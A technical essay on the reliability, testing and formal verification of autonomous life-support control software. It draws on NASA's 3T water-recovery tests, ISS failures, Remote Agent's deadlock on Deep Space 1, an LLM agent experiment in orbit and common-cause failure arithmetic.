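Slow failures break the assumption of a constant rate, and repeating short runs cannot make up for that. For example, a deposit might block a pipe after eight months in every habitat of a certain design. If engineers ran 1,000 of these habitats for six months each without a failure, they would have 4.4 million failure-free hours, and the 3/T formula would give at most a 1.5 per cent chance of failure in 900 days. Yet every mission would fail after eight months unless someone noticed the deposit and cleared it. Running a single habitat for a year would have revealed the blockage.

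## Long ground tests and experience in orbit

NASA has run life support equipment on the ground for long enough to encounter slow failures of this kind. Between 1995 and 2002, engineers at Johnson Space Center used 3T to control larger and larger pieces of equipment, eventually for sixteen months. Real pumps wear out and real bacteria die, so the equipment failed in ways that BioSim does not simulate. Evidence from orbit comes from the International Space Station, where crews have depended on the equipment for 26 years while flight controllers monitored it from the ground.

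### Gas transfer with a crew inside

In 1995 one man lived for 15 days in an airlock joined to a chamber of wheat, which absorbed his carbon dioxide and produced oxygen for him. The software monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and issued warnings. The 1997 test, which used the waste incinerator, lasted 91 days with a crew of two men and two women. 3T managed the oxygen and carbon dioxide from 6 October to 19 December, about 74 days. The wheat made enough oxygen for one of the four people, and more conventional equipment regenerated the air for the other three.

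Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, call the planning tier essential to this job. The incinerator used oxygen much faster than people do, so the software had to store enough for each burn while keeping the oxygen in the crew's air within limits. Germination, growth and harvest each needed a different control strategy. The planner worked, but Kortenkamp and colleagues found its timing too coarse and wanted more exact control over when each activity started and stopped.

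In earlier tests of this kind of control software, people had to watch readings and adjust settings by hand for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that 3T needed six to eight hours of human attention a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. A busy week would therefore have taken about 20 hours, over 80 per cent less than before.

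That saving applies to one console. According to Bonasso and colleagues, other equipment still needed operators, so the wider team worked three eight-hour shifts a day and never had to hand everything over to the software. NASA also allowed engineers to monitor and command 3T only from the test control room. The longest 3T test with people inside therefore had staff nearby at all hours, so it is better evidence that the software saved labour than that it could safely have run alone.

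People did some of the work throughout. Engineers had to calibrate the sensors and found it hard to tell when one needed it. They restarted the incinerator's software and reconnected its data links before each burn, copied data logs to a central computer three times a week, and retuned the control strategies as they learned how the plants behaved. When nutrient leaching killed some of the wheat, they planted extra crops and corrected the nutrient balance by hand. Schreckenghost and colleagues concluded that biological systems surprise their operators more often than chemical and mechanical ones.

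### Sixteen months of water recovery

The next job was a water plant with more than 200 sensors and actuators. Volunteers supplied urine and water from showers and hand-washing. Bacteria removed organic compounds and ammonia from this waste water, then a second machine forced it through fine membranes. A third evaporated more water out of the leftover brine, and a fourth gave the water a final cleaning with resin beds and ultraviolet light. No crew depended on the output, so a stoppage meant losing time and equipment but put nobody in danger.

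Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.8 per cent, with 84 hours lost. Schreckenghost and colleagues give almost the same percentage for a twelve-month test, which would mean about 110 lost hours. But 6,768 hours is only 282 days, roughly the length of the main test, which restarted in March 2001 and ended on 25 December. The sixteen months also include the start-up from January 2001 and an extra study that ran until April 2002.

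An average like this doesn't show the length of the longest stoppage, which matters most. The bacteria died after five or six hours without fresh water, and carbon dioxide in the small cabin considered earlier would reach NASA's limit in about four hours. Eighty-four one-hour stoppages would be a nuisance, but a single 84-hour stoppage would kill the bacteria and probably the crew.

The plant was also unusually tolerant of stoppages. If the membrane machine shut down, the evaporator kept supplying the polisher until the evaporator's tank was empty, and then both went into standby. Water backed up at the bacterial stage, so its feed pump slowed to a halt. The whole plant stopped this way without a central program coordinating it. Water recovery can pause like this because a habitat stores water, but carbon dioxide removal in a crewed cabin cannot.

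The controls team had set a goal of 95 per cent unattended operation, partly to get the water engineers used to the idea. For the first two weeks with all four machines running, the water team's manager wanted someone in the laboratory overnight and at weekends. From February 2001 nobody watched the plant continuously. A controls engineer checked it every six hours, including weekends, often from home over a dial-up connection. For security reasons the engineer could read the data remotely but not send commands, and so had to go to the laboratory to fix anything.

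### When one layer took down the others

3T is divided into tiers so that the lower ones can keep the equipment working if a higher one stops. That protection failed in the water test. About every six weeks, a corrupted data packet made the sequencer, the middle tier, stop reading its messages. The unread messages piled up in the server that linked the programs, and after about an hour the server crashed. The skill managers, which drove the hardware, crashed with it and left every pump and valve at its last setting.

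The software always seemed to fail after the last check, at about 11 at night. Once it crashed while a pump was emptying a tank. The pump ran the tank dry and pushed air into the resin beds, which staff had to repack by hand. Another time it crashed while the feed to the bacteria was running slowly. The membrane machine drained the vessel between the bacteria and itself, sucked in air at high pressure and ruined its membranes.

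The team gave each skill manager a timer as a simple fallback controller. If a manager received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its machine into a safe state. The evaporator, for example, would turn off its heaters and pump. Bonasso and colleagues report that the timers protected the plant from network failures for the rest of the test. The engineers had tested their procedures on simulated hardware before installing them, but they missed the flaw because it lay in the connections between programs.

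An earlier fault in a computer's power supply did more damage to the staff's trust. In spring 2000 the supply began to fail, and each failure reset the computer, which set the pump speeds to zero. Staff arrived one morning to find the bacteria dead, and growing new ones took two weeks. After more resets, the water team switched the software off and ran the pumps at fixed settings, judging that a pump was much less likely to fail than the controller. They waited two weeks after the repair before switching the software back on, and kept people on watch until it caught a failed pump. By the arithmetic of the previous section, one caught failure is very little evidence of reliability, but it did show that the sensors and software could detect a real fault and trigger protective action.

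Other problems took weeks or months to appear:

- All the software leaked memory, meaning that it failed to release memory it had finished using. The leaks were too small to show up in ordinary testing.
- Machines grew slower with age. A device that took a few seconds longer than usual to start would exceed the time its procedure allowed, and the software would report a failure.
- Pressure sensors, flow meters, a blower and the main membrane pump all deteriorated, often intermittently. The engineers needed about six months before they could readily tell a hardware fault from a software fault.
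- Almost every computer in the control system had to be replaced at some point.

Some of the software became inaccurate even though its code had not changed. One routine kept a running average of the organic carbon in the clean water and updated it only when water reached the product tank. Early on, dirty water rarely interrupted the flow, so the average was accurate. As the membranes and the evaporator's wicks aged, the interruptions became longer and more frequent, and the average drifted from the true value. The engineers fixed this by moving part of the calculation to the sequencer, which had access to flow readings that the original routine lacked.

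After the first month they discussed each such change at a weekly meeting before making it. This was sensible, but the 282 days still cover more than one version of the software. Even if they covered a single version and included no serious failure, the 3/T formula would still give an upper bound of one serious failure every 94 days.

The test also produced a way around the restart trouble that CASE later had. Power cuts and about 25 hardware breakdowns often forced the plant to restart, so the software recorded the plant's state every 30 seconds. After a restart, it checked each valve and pump, skipped the steps already done and resumed where it had stopped.

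### A job for the top tier

The water plant is weaker evidence for 3T's planner than for its two lower tiers. The four machines reacted to one another well enough that their work needed no planning, and the engineers set the goals for most of the test.

The exception came about halfway through, when some of the bacteria, which grew as a film inside eight long coiled tubes, became thick enough to block the flow. Staff cleared each tube by blowing air through it for several minutes. As the film matured, they had to do this at night and at weekends, and whenever they were late a tube clogged. A clogged tube also raised the pressure in the others, which could strip healthy bacteria off their walls.

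An engineer on the bacterial system asked whether the top tier could take over cleaning the tubes. The team wrote a scheduler that checked the tubes every hour, ranked them by pressure and time since their last cleaning, and turned up the air to clear them. By the end it was clearing one tube an hour, day and night. Bonasso and colleagues think the bacteria would not have survived the second half of the test without the scheduler. Air alone eventually stopped working on a few tubes, and staff had to open valves by hand.

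Clearing a tube by hand often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown, so the team gave staff a button that suspended the shutdown and left only the warning. The suspension ended by itself after 20 minutes, so the plant would not run indefinitely without automatic shutdown if someone forgot to turn it back on.

NASA kept using the approach, and in 2007 the team redesigned 3T around small controllers built into the equipment, with spares that could take over if one failed. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* describes the new version running a wastewater distiller in a year-long test, with people able to take over some or all of the work.

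### Why the space station never got a supervisor

Engineers had expected something similar in orbit long before 3T. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) traces the idea to the 1960s. The plan was for a central computer to adjust the settings of individual machines, coordinate them, and eventually diagnose their faults. Around 1990, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Boeing and the University of Alabama in Huntsville developed diagnostic software for Space Station Freedom, the design that became the International Space Station. They wanted a life support system that would evolve towards full autonomy, though one of the project's papers expressed doubt that complete automation was feasible, because the underlying processes and control strategies would need adjusting.

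NASA reduced Freedom's scope in 1991, and designers found supervisory control infeasible as they worked on the life support system. The station flew with a separate conventional controller for each machine. Planners still hoped to add supervisory control later, and a 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery. NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

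3T had run the water plant in Houston for more than a year before the deletion, but the software there mostly detected trouble and shut the affected machine down safely. People then found the cause and repaired it. Isolating a fault and restoring the function are much harder than detecting trouble and shutting down. The Houston engineers could also rewrite a procedure in an afternoon and watch the result in the next room.

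Equipment failures in orbit, such as the clogged urine processor, were frequent enough that NASA concentrated on making each machine more reliable and easier to maintain. The life support chapters of its 2010 and 2015 technology roadmaps left out automation. Interest revived in 2018, when UTC Aerospace Systems described a four-level controller for deep-space habitats, with a separate program that would estimate the most probable cause of a fault. Jones attributes the long delay mainly to scale, since NASA has had only one operating life support system of this kind in which to try such ideas, while carmakers have refined their electronics over decades and about a billion vehicles.

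### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

The false ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015 shows what the station's automation does by itself and what it leaves to people. Heat exchangers separate the ammonia in the two external cooling loops from the water that cools the cabin, but a breach in an exchanger could let ammonia into the water and from there into the air.

An alarm sounded on the International Space Station at 3:58 a.m. Houston time, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). The readings suggested an ammonia leak in Node 2, a module on the American side. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) recounts that software then stopped the ventilation, which would have spread any leaked ammonia. The crew followed their emergency procedure, left the American side and sealed themselves in the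 Russian segment. The response also took one ammonia loop and equipment in four modules out of service.

Controllers in Houston spent the day studying the data. By early afternoon, according to NASASpaceflight's *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (2015), they had told the station's commander that they were not entirely convinced there was a leak. Other expected signs of a leak were missing. The controllers traced the alarm to a unit that routes data from many sensors, and switching it off and on again returned the readings to normal. Shortly after 2 p.m. two astronauts went back in wearing masks, sampled the air and found no ammonia.

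It made sense for the software to stop the fans before anyone had diagnosed the problem, because stopping them is quick and easy to reverse, and in a real leak any delay could be fatal. A large team of specialists then took about ten hours to decide that the cabin was safe. Two days later, NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for 16 January recorded that half the power loads in three modules were still off because their cooling had not yet been restored.

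A crew on the way to Mars would have to make that decision largely alone, and might lack a refuge as good as the Russian segment, whose own oxygen generator and carbon dioxide remover were running that day. A diagnostic program aboard could be misled if all its evidence passed through the faulty data unit, because the readings would consistently point to a leak that did not exist.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype for this case. Conventional software immediately isolates the ventilation. An LLM agent then asks the crew whether they smelled or saw anything, and sends a robot into the closed module to measure the air, which gives the crew some evidence that does not pass through the suspect unit. Ordinary programs, not the LLM, rank the possible causes and carry out commands. The agent may not declare the module safe, and a single clean reading from the robot does not count as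 proof that it is.

The design assigns authority appropriately, but it has so far been shown to work in only one complete run, which used a simulated ammonia reading. The designers have not yet measured whether the system makes diagnosis faster or more accurate.

### Six channels and one wire

Two computers in the station's Zvezda module control the whole Russian segment, including the equipment that makes oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. Each has three channels that do the same work, so it can keep running if one fails. The manufacturer tested the design continuously for four weeks, introducing faults and overloading it beyond its specified limits. The company concluded that it was the most reliable control system for space so far, according to SpaceNews' *Astrium Space Infrastructure*.

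Experience in orbit at first supported this. Each computer lost a channel in the autumn of 2003, and NASA's *ISS On-Orbit Status 7 June 2004* (2004) shows both still working on their two remaining channels more than six months later.

On 13 June 2007 all six channels lost power together. The space shuttle Atlantis was docked at the time and astronauts were reconfiguring the solar arrays, so suspicion fell on electrical noise from the new arrays. According to *Space Station* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), in which the former mission controller James Oberg draws on NASA's internal report, the crew suspected a power-monitoring device and bypassed it with jumper cables. Four channels restarted on 15 June, and NASA announced a day later that all six were working (Cowing, *ISS Computers Are Starting To Behave*, 2007).

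The cause took weeks to find. When the cosmonauts took the equipment apart, they found wet, corroded connector pins on the power monitor, which was there to protect the computers by switching them off during a power surge. It did this through a single command line that reached all three processing units. Corrosion had short-circuited that line and produced a false command to switch off, making the monitor a common cause of failure for all three units.

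The water came from a malfunctioning dehumidifier nearby, which released bursts of moisture and blew cold air over the cables. A fault in one part of the life support system had therefore disabled the computers that ran other parts of it. To predict this failure, a fault tree for the computers would have had to include the air conditioning, and a simulator would have had to model condensation on one particular connector. Four weeks of testing would also have missed it, because the corrosion took much longer to develop.

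Oberg went further than the facts require when he wrote that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. The station had more than 50 days of oxygen, according to Astronomy, and the crew restored the computers in three days with cables they already had. A Mars crew could have done the same if they had thought of it. But they would have lacked the docked shuttle that kept the station pointing the right way, the replacement computers that arrived by cargo ship, and quick conversations with the engineers who knew the wiring. Their survival would have depended on their reserves of air and on whether the ship could keep its solar panels facing the Sun.

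### A language model in orbit

Most autonomy experiments in space have not involved life support. Remote Agent briefly controlled an uncrewed NASA probe in 1999, and on the station NASA has tested software that advises astronauts or runs a procedure after one of them approves it. A version of 3T once monitored, but did not control, the checks astronauts made on the space shuttle's robotic arm. Kortenkamp and colleagues say it kept track of the procedure despite lost data and unexpected actions by the crew.

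In September 2025, an LLM agent called ASTREA ran on a computer mounted outside the station's Columbus laboratory, where it helped to control the temperature of its own processor. Mousist (2025) describes it as, to the author's knowledge, the first LLM agent to supervise a control system in space.

A small reinforcement learning program controlled the processor, slowing or switching off 15 of its 16 cores to keep the chip below 57 °C while getting as much work out of it as possible. The language model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, shared the remaining core. At intervals it read a summary of recent performance and recommended a new value for one setting, which governs how much the controller experiments instead of repeating what has worked. The controller kept running whether or not advice arrived.

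The language model took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to answer. On the ground, where temperatures changed slowly, that did little harm. In orbit the station passes from sunlight to shadow about every 45 minutes, and advice based on one could arrive during the other. Mousist first had the model review the data every 15 minutes, then every 90, the length of one orbit:

| Test | Model's review interval | Times over the limit, without and with the model | Processor use, without and with the model |
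|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, 24 hours | 60 minutes | 89 and 51 | 16% and 16% |
| Orbit | 15 minutes | 66 and 82 | 40% and 23% |
| Orbit | 90 minutes | 66 and 22 | 40% and 48% |

The increase from 66 to 82 is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so it may be chance. The drop in processor use is harder to dismiss as chance. With 15-minute reviews, the computer did much less work but stayed no cooler. The improvement with 90-minute reviews is large, but both orbital comparisons use the same baseline figures, and Mousist chose the longer interval after seeing the shorter one fail.

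The longer interval worked because each orbit resembles the last, so old advice was still good when the same conditions returned. The language model was no faster in the second test. Faults in a habitat do not follow such a regular schedule. Mousist's rule is that a language model should not intervene in real time unless it answers much faster than the process changes. By that rule, an eight-minute answer would be acceptable for a slow rise in carbon dioxide but too slow for an ammonia leak. Faster hardware will let language models handle faster changes, and ASTREA ran on a processor with no AI accelerator. Nothing aboard the station depended on the result, so the experiment provides little evidence of how such an agent would manage a crew's air.

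### One station's worth of data

The failures in this section spread from one system to another. A bad data packet ruined a set of membranes, and a dehumidifier switched off a computer. Simulated faults usually don't spread this way, because the engineers who choose them tend to think about one system at a time. A long operating record also includes what staff do, such as forgetting to clear a tube or switching off the controller because they no longer trust it.

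Such records can also improve simulators. The Johnson team shared the water plant's code and data logs with other researchers, and several groups built models of its machines. Once engineers know that a connector can corrode near a dehumidifier, they can add that fault to the next simulation and look for similar faults.

Counting events is less useful because there are so few. The first complete failure of the Russian computers came almost seven years after Zvezda's launch. One failure in seven years suggests about a 30 per cent chance of failure in a 900-day mission, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 86 per cent. Engineers also replaced the computers afterwards, so the estimate is for equipment no longer in use.

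The station's whole history is not enough either. Crews have lived aboard since November 2000, or about 228,000 hours, and no one has died of a life support failure. By the 3/T formula, that record still allows a failure rate that would kill the crew on roughly one 900-day mission in four. The record also reflects support from Houston and Moscow and regular cargo deliveries, which a crew near Mars could not rely on in the same way. New commercial stations would add to the total if their operators published their failures, but each would add only one year of data per year of flight.

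## Verification and fault tolerance of unattended software

Operating hours accumulate too slowly to show that serious failures are rare, so engineers can also analyse the program itself for faults that a test would almost never trigger. This analysis can cover every case, but it applies to a written description of the software and its surroundings, and any mistake in the description carries over into the proof.

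### Searching every order of events

*Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) describes model checking. An engineer writes a simplified model of a program, with its states and the allowed moves between them, and specifies a property that should always hold. The model checker starts from the initial states and follows every allowed move, recording the states it has visited, until it runs out of new states or reaches one that breaks the property. If it reaches a bad state, it prints the moves that led there so the engineer can replay the failure.

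The method suits programs that run at the same time, because their steps can interleave differently on every run. Suppose a monitor program measures carbon dioxide and a control program adjusts a fan. The monitor posts a reading, signals the controller and waits for a reply. The controller adjusts the fan, replies and waits for the next reading. Before a program with nothing to do goes to sleep, it checks whether the other has already sent something.

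If the reading arrives before the controller's check, the controller finds it and stays awake. If it arrives once the controller is asleep, the signal wakes the controller. The trouble comes when it arrives between the check and the sleep:

| Step | Monitor | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Still measuring | Checks for a reading and finds none |
| 2 | Posts the reading and sends the signal | Still awake, so the signal has no effect |
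| 3 | Checks for a reply, finds none and goes to sleep | About to go to sleep |
| 4 | Asleep | Goes to sleep, relying on the check in step 1 |

Each program is now waiting for a signal that only the other can send, so neither will operate the fan again. Engineers call this a deadlock. The usual fix is a critical section, which makes the check and the sleep a single step that no other program can interrupt.

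Testing is bad at finding this fault. If the gap between the check and the sleep lasts 10 microseconds, and one reading arrives every second at a random moment, about one reading in 100,000 arrives during the gap. The programs would then freeze about once every 28 hours, and a four-hour test would miss the fault 87 per cent of the time. A model checker ignores how long each step takes and tries all three orders.

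The main limit on model checking is the number of states. A habitat with 20 valves, each open or closed, has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Some model checkers use logical formulas that each cover a huge set of states, instead of listing states one by one. Pecheur reports that one of these took less than a minute to check NASA's model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars, which has about 10^50 states. This was possible partly because every state was at most three steps from the start. Most programs are harder to check, so engineers have to simplify them, and the simplified version can leave out a fault. A property that holds for a model with four components may also fail with five.

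### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA has compared model checking with testing and flight on one piece of AI control software. In October 1998 it launched Deep Space 1, an uncrewed probe, to try out 12 new technologies, including a control program called Remote Agent. Remote Agent's planner turned goals into a schedule. Its Executive broke the schedule into commands and checked that they worked. A model-based diagnosis program called Livingstone tracked the state of the hardware and suggested repairs.

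*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes software that commanded a probe's ion engine, camera, navigation and attitude control systems, and a set of power switches. Operators gave it only two goals for the flight: to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position from pictures of asteroids, and to run the ion engine for no more than 12 hours. A single command from the ground or from the probe's ordinary fault protection would switch the software off.

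Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of the Executive with a model checker called SPIN, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. This part stops tasks from making conflicting demands, such as one turning the camera on while another turns it off. Each task locks the setting it needs. A background program checks that the locked settings still hold and interrupts the affected tasks if one does not.

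The group spent 12 person-weeks condensing about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and about a week checking it. Each SPIN search covered up to 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. The group checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked setting stops holding, every task relying on it eventually stops. They found five errors, which the developers agreed testing would not have caught. In one, which had the same pattern as the fan example, the background program checked for changes, found none, and went to sleep just after a change had arrived.

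The most realistic rigs for testing the Remote Agent on the ground included flight hardware and ran in real time, so the team could complete only ten tests on one of them in four weeks (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). The team ran most tests on faster, cruder simulators. As the flight approached, a review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes because every repair would put less-tested code on the probe. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and design the flight plan to avoid it.

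Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May 1999. It produced a plan, then a new one when the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop. Its Executive had frozen, although the rest of the software and the probe were healthy.

Since the probe was in no danger, the team left the software running while they collected data. Controllers halted it at 4:10 p.m., according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*. It had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), credits this first run with 29 hours of control, but the team knew for the last nine that the Executive was stuck.

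A missing critical section caused the freeze by letting two tasks in the Executive go to sleep, each waiting for the other. The team had not seen this in about 3,000 runs on the ground, which included more than 300 hours on JPL's flight testbed. By the 3/T formula, 300 failure-free hours are still consistent with a failure rate as high as one every 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure in the first 20 hours of flight is 18 per cent, so the testing had not ruled out an early freeze.

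The team quickly wrote a repair, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the team designed a six-hour plan to cover the remaining objectives, tested it overnight, and prepared a procedure in case the freeze happened again. On Friday, Remote Agent handled three simulated faults: an electronics unit that needed restarting, a failed sensor and a stuck thruster. It met all its objectives, but another software problem lost a message about the ion engine, leaving Remote Agent's record of the engine out of step with its real state, which turned out to be harmless.

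That weekend the Ames group tested whether their method would have found the fault. They knew only that it involved communication between two programs. Some of them read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to colleagues without pointing to the likely bug. By Sunday morning the colleagues had built a model, and the model checker had reported the deadlock. The group had found the same mistake in 1997 in a different part of the Executive. Programmers had written the faulty code after the 1997 check ended, and the Ames group had not been assigned to check the whole program and lacked the resources to do so.

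This is strong evidence that model checking finds dangerous faults that testing misses. It also shows how narrow a verification result can be, since the check covered only one part of one version of the software. A freeze would be more dangerous in a habitat than on the probe, which could wait nine hours while people investigated. In the 90-cubic-metre cabin of the LLM trial, the same freeze with carbon dioxide removal switched off would add about 7 mmHg of carbon dioxide in nine hours, more than twice NASA's limit.

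### Planner models and plans that nobody has listed

The absence of deadlock is easy to specify, because no program should ever freeze. Planners are harder to verify. A planner combines a general search program with a model of the particular spacecraft, and Pecheur recommends treating the two separately. Specialists can check the search program once, as compiler writers do with a compiler, but the model changes with every mission. About 45 per cent of the problem reports on Remote Agent's planner concerned its model, according to Bernard and colleagues.

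Software can find contradictions in a model. Suppose that in a model, a carbon dioxide remover runs whenever its power is on and goes to standby whenever its filter is full. If both conditions are true, the model puts the remover in two states at once. Pecheur's group wrote a translator that lets engineers look for such contradictions in Livingstone models without learning the model checker's language. But a consistent model can still be false. If it allows five minutes for a remover to start and the real one takes thirty, the air may go bad even though every proof based on the model is valid. The testers of Remote Agent's planner made a similar mistake when they assumed that the probe needed at most 20 minutes to turn, when some turns took over an hour.

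The planner could also fail with a correct model if its search ran out of time. The team could not list every possible plan, so at first it chose tests that covered every pair of parameter values. Ten parameters with five values each have almost ten million combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover all the pairs. The method missed a failure that depended on three values together: the engine's start-up time, the time left before the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn.

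Late in the project, the team worked out by hand the 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. Nayak and colleagues report that these tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times. The team accepted that failure rate for a two-day experiment. A habitat planner with the same weakness would have about a 5 per cent chance of failing at least once if it had to replan after ten serious faults.

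Checking one plan is easier than proving that a planner never makes a bad one. An independent program can compare each plan with the flight rules before the plan is carried out. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) describes how NASA's Earth Observing One satellite applied this idea at several levels. The operating procedures, the planner, the program that carried out plans, the basic flight software and the hardware could each enforce the same rules. The planner began as a six-month trial and ran the satellite from 2004 to 2017. That is a far longer record than Remote Agent's, but the satellite had no crew. If every level enforced the same mistaken rule, the mistake would go undetected.

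Chien found that engineers had relied mostly on tests and reviews for the autonomy software that had flown in space. Writing an exact specification takes a lot of work, and the specification may still be wrong. Time, geometry and continuously changing resources are hard to represent. Complete searches take too long, and few people have the skill to set up the analysis.

Testing leaves faults behind too. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's highly verified software, and a rate of 1.4 from a broader survey. The planner NASA was then preparing for its Perseverance Mars rover had about 56,000 lines, and a program of that size would contain between 6 and 78 defects at those rates.

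In one approach, a language model translates a plan from ordinary language into a formal model and a formal requirement, and a model checker then decides whether the plan meets the requirement. This saves experts a lot of labour, but the verdict depends on the translation, so a person or another system has to check the translation.

### Learned controllers and language models

A small neural network is a fixed formula, so software can sometimes prove limits on its output. For example, a toy network might set a fan based on x, the carbon dioxide reading in mmHg. One unit calculates max(0, x), another calculates max(0, x − 1), and the fan setting is the first result minus the second. An engineer wants to prove that the setting is never negative when x is between 1 and 3.

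Over that range max(0, x) lies between 1 and 3, and max(0, x − 1) lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting the largest value of one from the smallest value of the other gives −1, so this calculation does not prove the property. It is too pessimistic because the two results cannot take those values at the same time. Splitting the range in half helps. For x between 1 and 2, the lowest possible setting is 1 − 1 = 0, and for x between 2 and 3 it is 2 − 2 = 0. The setting is therefore never negative. (In fact it is always 1.)

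Larger networks need many more splits, and in the worst case the number doubles with every unit added. The method therefore works best for small controllers with a few sensor readings as input. Even then, the proof covers only the fan setting, and extending it to the air requires a correct model of the fan and the cabin.

An LLM agent is hard to verify directly because it has billions of parameters, reads free text and may answer the same question differently each time. Some parts of its job, such as keeping carbon dioxide below a limit, have an exact specification, but others, such as explaining a fault clearly to a frightened crew, do not. The more promising approach is to verify the ordinary software around the agent without proving anything about the agent itself. The model of the system allows the agent to send any command at any moment, and a model checker searches for a sequence of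 events that causes harm.

Suppose a habitat has two carbon dioxide removers, and a small program called a gate blocks any command to switch one off if the other is already off. Starting with both on, the agent can reach three of the four combinations of on and off, but never the one with both off. This proof holds for any language model, including a hostile one. Replacing the model restarts the count of failure-free hours but does not affect the proof, which is a large advantage.

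The gate needs a critical section of its own. Without one, if the agent and an astronaut each asked to switch off a different remover at the same instant, the gate could check both requests while both removers were on, and approve both. The gate also does not help with inaction, because an agent that never responds to a broken remover has not sent a forbidden command.

### Backups that fail together

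Duplicate equipment can protect against some failures that no proof prevents. In NASA's dormant habitat test, three flight computers ran identical copies of the software, and a voting program passed on the command that the majority sent. If each computer independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, two or more would fail about three times in a million.

Voting protects against a broken computer or a corrupted message but not against a design error, because identical programs given the same data will produce the same wrong answer. Pecheur therefore calls ordinary redundancy unsuitable for software. Separately written programs do better, but they still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In NASA's test, Aaseng and colleagues ran the fault detection programs on all three flight computers, but the scheduler and the program that carried out its schedules ran on a separate Linux computer,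 so voting did not protect them.

The same problem affects pumps, valves and removers. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a course on estimating habitat risks, gives the example of two valves that sit on redundant lines and have a similar design, manufacturer and workload. Whatever makes one fail is likely to affect the other.

A small shared cause has a surprisingly large effect. Let p be the chance that one unit fails during a mission, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that disables every unit. The chance that both units of a pair fail is

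βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1/1,000 and no shared cause, the pair fails once in a million missions. If β is 5 per cent, the formula gives

0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051,

or about once in 19,600 missions, 51 times as often. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause, so adding a third unit hardly helps:

| Failures with a shared cause | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
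| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Jones, the NASA engineer who wrote the history of life support automation, also concludes that typical levels of common-cause failure cancel the benefit of adding more than two identical units, and that reliable life support needs systems of different designs, perhaps three to five of them. The right value of β, the fraction of failures that are shared, is uncertain for a habitat. According to *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, data on launch vehicles are so limited that the centre uses general figures from the US nuclear regulator. Estimating β for software is harder still. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) point out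 that most methods estimate β from operating records. They propose looking for the features that link redundant programs and could make them fail together.

Spare parts protect against some shared causes of failure but not others. In *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, Jones distinguishes a common event, such as a power surge that destroys every machine that is switched on, from a common mode, such as a design defect in every machine. A spare on a shelf survives the surge but has the same defect. Jones (2016) thinks the space station's history of life support failures points to problems that will probably require design changes, which a crew on the way to Mars could not easily make.

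Jones (2025) recommends equipment from different manufacturers, using different technologies, with no shared control, power or location. A central AI controller for life support conflicts with the advice on control, because one fault in it can disable several pieces of equipment at once. Two removers of different designs on separate power lines might fail together once in a million missions. If one program runs both, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per mission of leaving both off at the wrong moment, the chance of losing them rises about a hundredfold. A spare remover that can start without the central program avoids most of that increase.

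### Restarting a failed program

CASE runs a process manager and a duplicate on each of its computers, and the managers have a table of which programs depend on which. When Bonasso and colleagues killed the program that displays procedures, the managers also shut down the programs that run procedures and link them to the planner, then restarted all of them in order. In the hardest test, the researchers paused the duplicate manager and killed both the main manager and the ontology. Once resumed, the duplicate restarted the main manager, which restored the rest.

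These tests show that CASE can restart its programs, but not that it can resume its work where it stopped. After the crash, only the procedure software has a record of what had already happened. The planner lacks that record and plans from the beginning, so its plan would fail on a base whose life support was already running.

Bonasso and colleagues say the planner could continue from where it stopped if CASE had saved a record of the situation. They planned to have the ontology save its contents periodically and reload them after a crash. Saved records can be out of date, though. If CASE saves at 10:00:00, switches a remover off at 10:00:20 and crashes five seconds later, the reloaded record will still show the remover as on. The software therefore has to check the record against the actual state of the equipment before it acts, as the Houston water plant's software did.

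Another remedy is to describe the goal as a state instead of an action. Remote Agent's Executive worked with goals such as "keep this device on from one time to another", and sent commands only if the device was off. If the device is already on after a restart, the Executive sends no command and nothing fails. But the Executive has to know whether the device is on, and a lost message, like the one on Deep Space 1, can make that knowledge wrong.

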